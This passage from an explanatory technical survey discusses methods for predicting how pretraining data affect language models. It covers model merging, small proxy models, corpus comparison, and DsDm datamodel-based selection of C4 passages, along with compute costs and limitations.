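| Two Wikipedia topics | 20 | 0.942 | 0.993 |

On new text from the same blocks, evaluating each copy only on its own kind of text and averaging the results gave higher correlations (0.96 to 0.98) than merging did (0.77 to 0.95).

Na and colleagues also trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 14 pairs of academic fields. These models' perplexities correlated at 0.926 with those of merged 130-million-parameter models and at 0.907 with those of 130-million-parameter models trained on both fields. Na and colleagues emphasize that merging predicted the larger models better on average, but the small models trained on both fields did better on eight of the 12 test sets. With only 14 pairs, the difference in averages is weak evidence for either method. The more important result is that merging did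 about as well with far less training.

The savings grow quickly because each new block requires training only one more copy, however many sets include it. All 231 pairs of the 22 academic fields need 128 copies, which take 640 GPU-hours. The paper reports 2,688 GPU-hours for training on every pair directly, but that number seems to be the token count in billions. At the paper's rate of five GPU-hours per billion tokens, the figure should be about 13,400, so the saving is larger than the paper reports.

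Averaging parameters is unlikely to work for models that have little in common. These copies were all trained on the same first 42 billion tokens, then on at most 27 billion more. Na and colleagues don't know how much shared training the method needs or how far the copies can diverge. The method would be hard to apply to pretraining from scratch, where there is no shared model to start from. They also compared only sets with the same number of blocks or fields, and measured only perplexity.

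### Whether data affect small and large models alike

All of these methods are more useful if a change in the data affects small and large models in the same way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* tested this by training language models of several sizes, up to 760 million parameters, on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods chose the other four. For each smaller size, the researchers compared the models' losses on six sets of test text with those of the largest models, across all ten datasets.

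The number of training tokens grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew with the square of model size. A 57-million-parameter model took 175 times less computation than the largest one, and its losses generally correlated highly with the larger model's. For a 40-million-parameter model, which took 370 times less computation, the correlation was still high on four test sets but much lower on the question sets SQuAD and TriviaQA. Each correlation is based on only ten datasets, some of them very different, so the results are weaker evidence about small changes to one dataset.

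A proxy can be informative even if it is bad at a task, because its loss, like an image classifier's margin, can change before its answers do. On HellaSwag and COPA, where a model chooses between possible continuations, small models did no better than random guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with those of the largest models.

Datamodels need agreement on each example, which agreement on a whole test set doesn't guarantee. The 57-million-parameter models matched the largest ones on most individual HellaSwag examples, but matched them less well on SQuAD.

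The researchers also tested whether attribution scores from small image classifiers could predict the outputs of large ones, using TRAK to estimate the scores. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with networks 1,000 times smaller than the largest. On CIFAR-10, it dropped substantially only with networks more than 1,000 times smaller. But the datamodeling scores were low to begin with, and a more accurate attribution method might reveal differences between small and large networks that TRAK misses.

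### Choosing the better of two corpora

Developers often have to choose between whole text corpora. Magnusson and colleagues measured how often they could identify the better corpus using small models. They trained 1,050 language models on 25 corpora, with 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. The corpora included well-known public collections, mixtures of them, and differently filtered versions. For each corpus, they trained one run at each smaller size and all three at the largest on 100 tokens per parameter. They stopped the other runs early to save computation.

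Training these models took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours, compared with about 1,400 A100 hours for the 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks. Magnusson and colleagues describe them as the most extensive open set of models that vary in both data and scale. They aren't suitable for fitting datamodels, because 25 hand-made corpora are too few and too specialized to estimate the effects of individual documents.

For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, the study checked whether the one that gave better results at a small model size also did so at one billion parameters. It averaged accuracy over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and over three seeds for the largest models. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the computation needed for the largest one.

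An accuracy of 80% means about 60 wrong decisions out of 300. Some of these probably don't matter much, because two corpora can be so close that which one looks better depends on the random seeds. In others, one corpus may be better for small models and the other for large ones. The researchers often saw the corpora's rankings change as models grew, but could not easily separate real changes from noise.

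Scaling laws should help with real changes, since they extrapolate a trend for each corpus. One of the methods that Magnusson and colleagues tested predicts loss from the amount of computation C, and then accuracy from loss:

L = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The other letters are constants fitted separately for each corpus, and this α is unrelated to the subsampling fraction. None of the eight variants led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at one size with the same amount of computation. A likely reason is that each extra constant must be estimated from noisy results, and the errors grow when the curve extends far beyond the data.

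Predictability varied widely by benchmark. Very small models could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but even models close to full size could hardly predict results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. At small sizes, measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy often helped. For two programming benchmarks, it raised the share of correct decisions from near chance to about 80%. On several benchmarks, more than 80% of decisions based on this measure were correct with 0.01% of the computation of a full-size run.

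Magnusson and colleagues say that developers use both approaches. The team behind DCLM, a public web dataset, ranked corpora at a single small scale, and Meta's Llama 3 team extrapolated scaling laws. Developers have usually checked their choice by training one large model on the chosen corpus, which can't show whether a rejected corpus would have been better. Na and colleagues add that technical reports usually describe the final mixture but seldom the alternatives that developers tried. Most of the public evidence on how well small ablations work therefore comes from models with about a billion parameters.

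### Selecting documents with estimated datamodels

*DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) selects individual passages of text. Its method, DsDm, estimates a linear datamodel of the loss on each example from a target task, then averages each passage's weight over those examples. A negative weight means that the passage helps, since it lowers the loss. If the passages' effects add up, the best training set of size k consists of the k passages with the lowest average weights.

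DsDm selected training data from C4, a collection of web text divided into about 217 million passages of 1,024 tokens. Retraining enough models to estimate a weight for each passage was infeasible, so DsDm estimated the weights using TRAK with four language models of 125 million parameters. The paper compared DsDm with random selection and two methods that select text resembling a chosen reference: a classifier like the one used for GPT-3, and DSIR, which matches the frequencies of words and short phrases.

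In the first experiment, they selected data separately for each of four tasks and trained new 125-million-parameter models on it. DsDm did best on three of the tasks. On the fourth, LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the similarity methods did about as well. On SQuAD and a set of questions about algorithms, the similarity methods did not consistently beat random selection, even though their choices looked more relevant. Some of the passages that DsDm ranked highest looked like nonsense. Training on the passages it ranked worst for SQuAD gave worse results than training on random ones, which is direct evidence that the ranking is informative.

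In the second experiment, they chose data for three tasks together (SQuAD, LAMBADA and Jeopardy trivia questions), trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. The table gives average accuracies calculated from the individual results. The last column is for a larger model trained with twice the computation.

| Type of benchmark | DsDm, 1.3 billion | Random data, 1.3 billion | Random data, 1.8 billion |
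|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 54.4% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Language understanding | 60.5% | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| Reading comprehension | 33.0% | 27.1% | 29.3% |
| Symbolic problems | 9.4% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| World knowledge | 34.3% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| All 15 benchmarks | 38.3% | 36.3% | 38.3% |

On average, DsDm matched the model trained with twice the computation, as the researchers claim. But nearly all of the improvement came from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the two categories most similar to SQuAD and Jeopardy, so DsDm's advantage could be much larger or smaller on a different set of benchmarks. The two similarity methods averaged 35–36%, slightly worse than random selection, and did not beat it even when given the same three target tasks as DsDm. SemDeDup, which removes passages with similar meanings, averaged 36.4%.

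DsDm also saves less computation than a twofold gain suggests, because it requires calculating a gradient for each passage. Each gradient takes about as much work as training on the passage once. For 217 million passages and four models, that is about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, more than three times the computation of the 1.3-billion-parameter run. The method saves computation overall only when the selected data are used to train larger models or several models. Engstrom and colleagues similarly note that developers typically train much larger models and can reuse the gradients.

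Proxies also seem to need more computation for selecting data than for comparing whole datasets. *Small-to-Large Generalization* used DsDm with proxies of several sizes to select data for a 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy beat random selection, but the gains began to shrink once a proxy used only a quarter of the large model's computation. In the same paper's comparisons of whole datasets, the proxy's losses usually agreed with the large model's even when the proxy used 175 times less computation.

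These experiments test the selected sets by training on them, which doesn't show whether the datamodels would predict the loss for an arbitrary set of passages. Errors in individual weights may also cancel in a large selection. A linear datamodel doesn't penalize choosing many redundant passages, so selecting passages one at a time could work better.

### Documents or sources

Fitting datamodels by retraining is very likely infeasible for individual pretraining documents, partly because of the computation required and partly because most documents have effects far too small to measure. Suppose that removing a million documents lowers a model's average benchmark accuracy by one percentage point, with each document contributing equally. If accuracy also varies by one point between random seeds, it would take about four trillion training runs to reduce the typical error in one document's estimated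 effect to the size of the effect itself.

Retraining-based surrogates are more feasible when a target depends on a few documents, such as the only pages that mention an obscure fact. By Lin and colleagues' bound, the number of runs then depends mainly on how many documents matter. But they still trained over 12,000 networks in their search for 50 poisoned images. That many runs of the billion-parameter model above would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Zhang and colleagues studied counterfactual memorization with less compute, but they trained 400 small models per collection and only compared averages.

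Sources are much easier to study than individual examples because there are few of them and each has a large effect. The billion-parameter runs in *RegMix* suggest that a few hundred tiny models can rank mixtures well, and developers often need to choose between mixtures. A developer deciding how much code to include doesn't need to estimate the effect of every program.

However, a source-level surrogate can't distinguish good documents from bad ones within a source. All of DsDm's gains came from choosing passages within C4, which a mixture regression would usually treat as one source. Splitting sources into smaller groups, such as websites or programming languages, would capture some of these differences but require more proxy runs. A source's average effect also can't explain why a model gives a particular answer. Surrogates fitted by retraining have predicted such answers for small groups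 of fine-tuning documents, including some answers that depended on combinations of groups, but no one has shown this for the pretraining of a large model.
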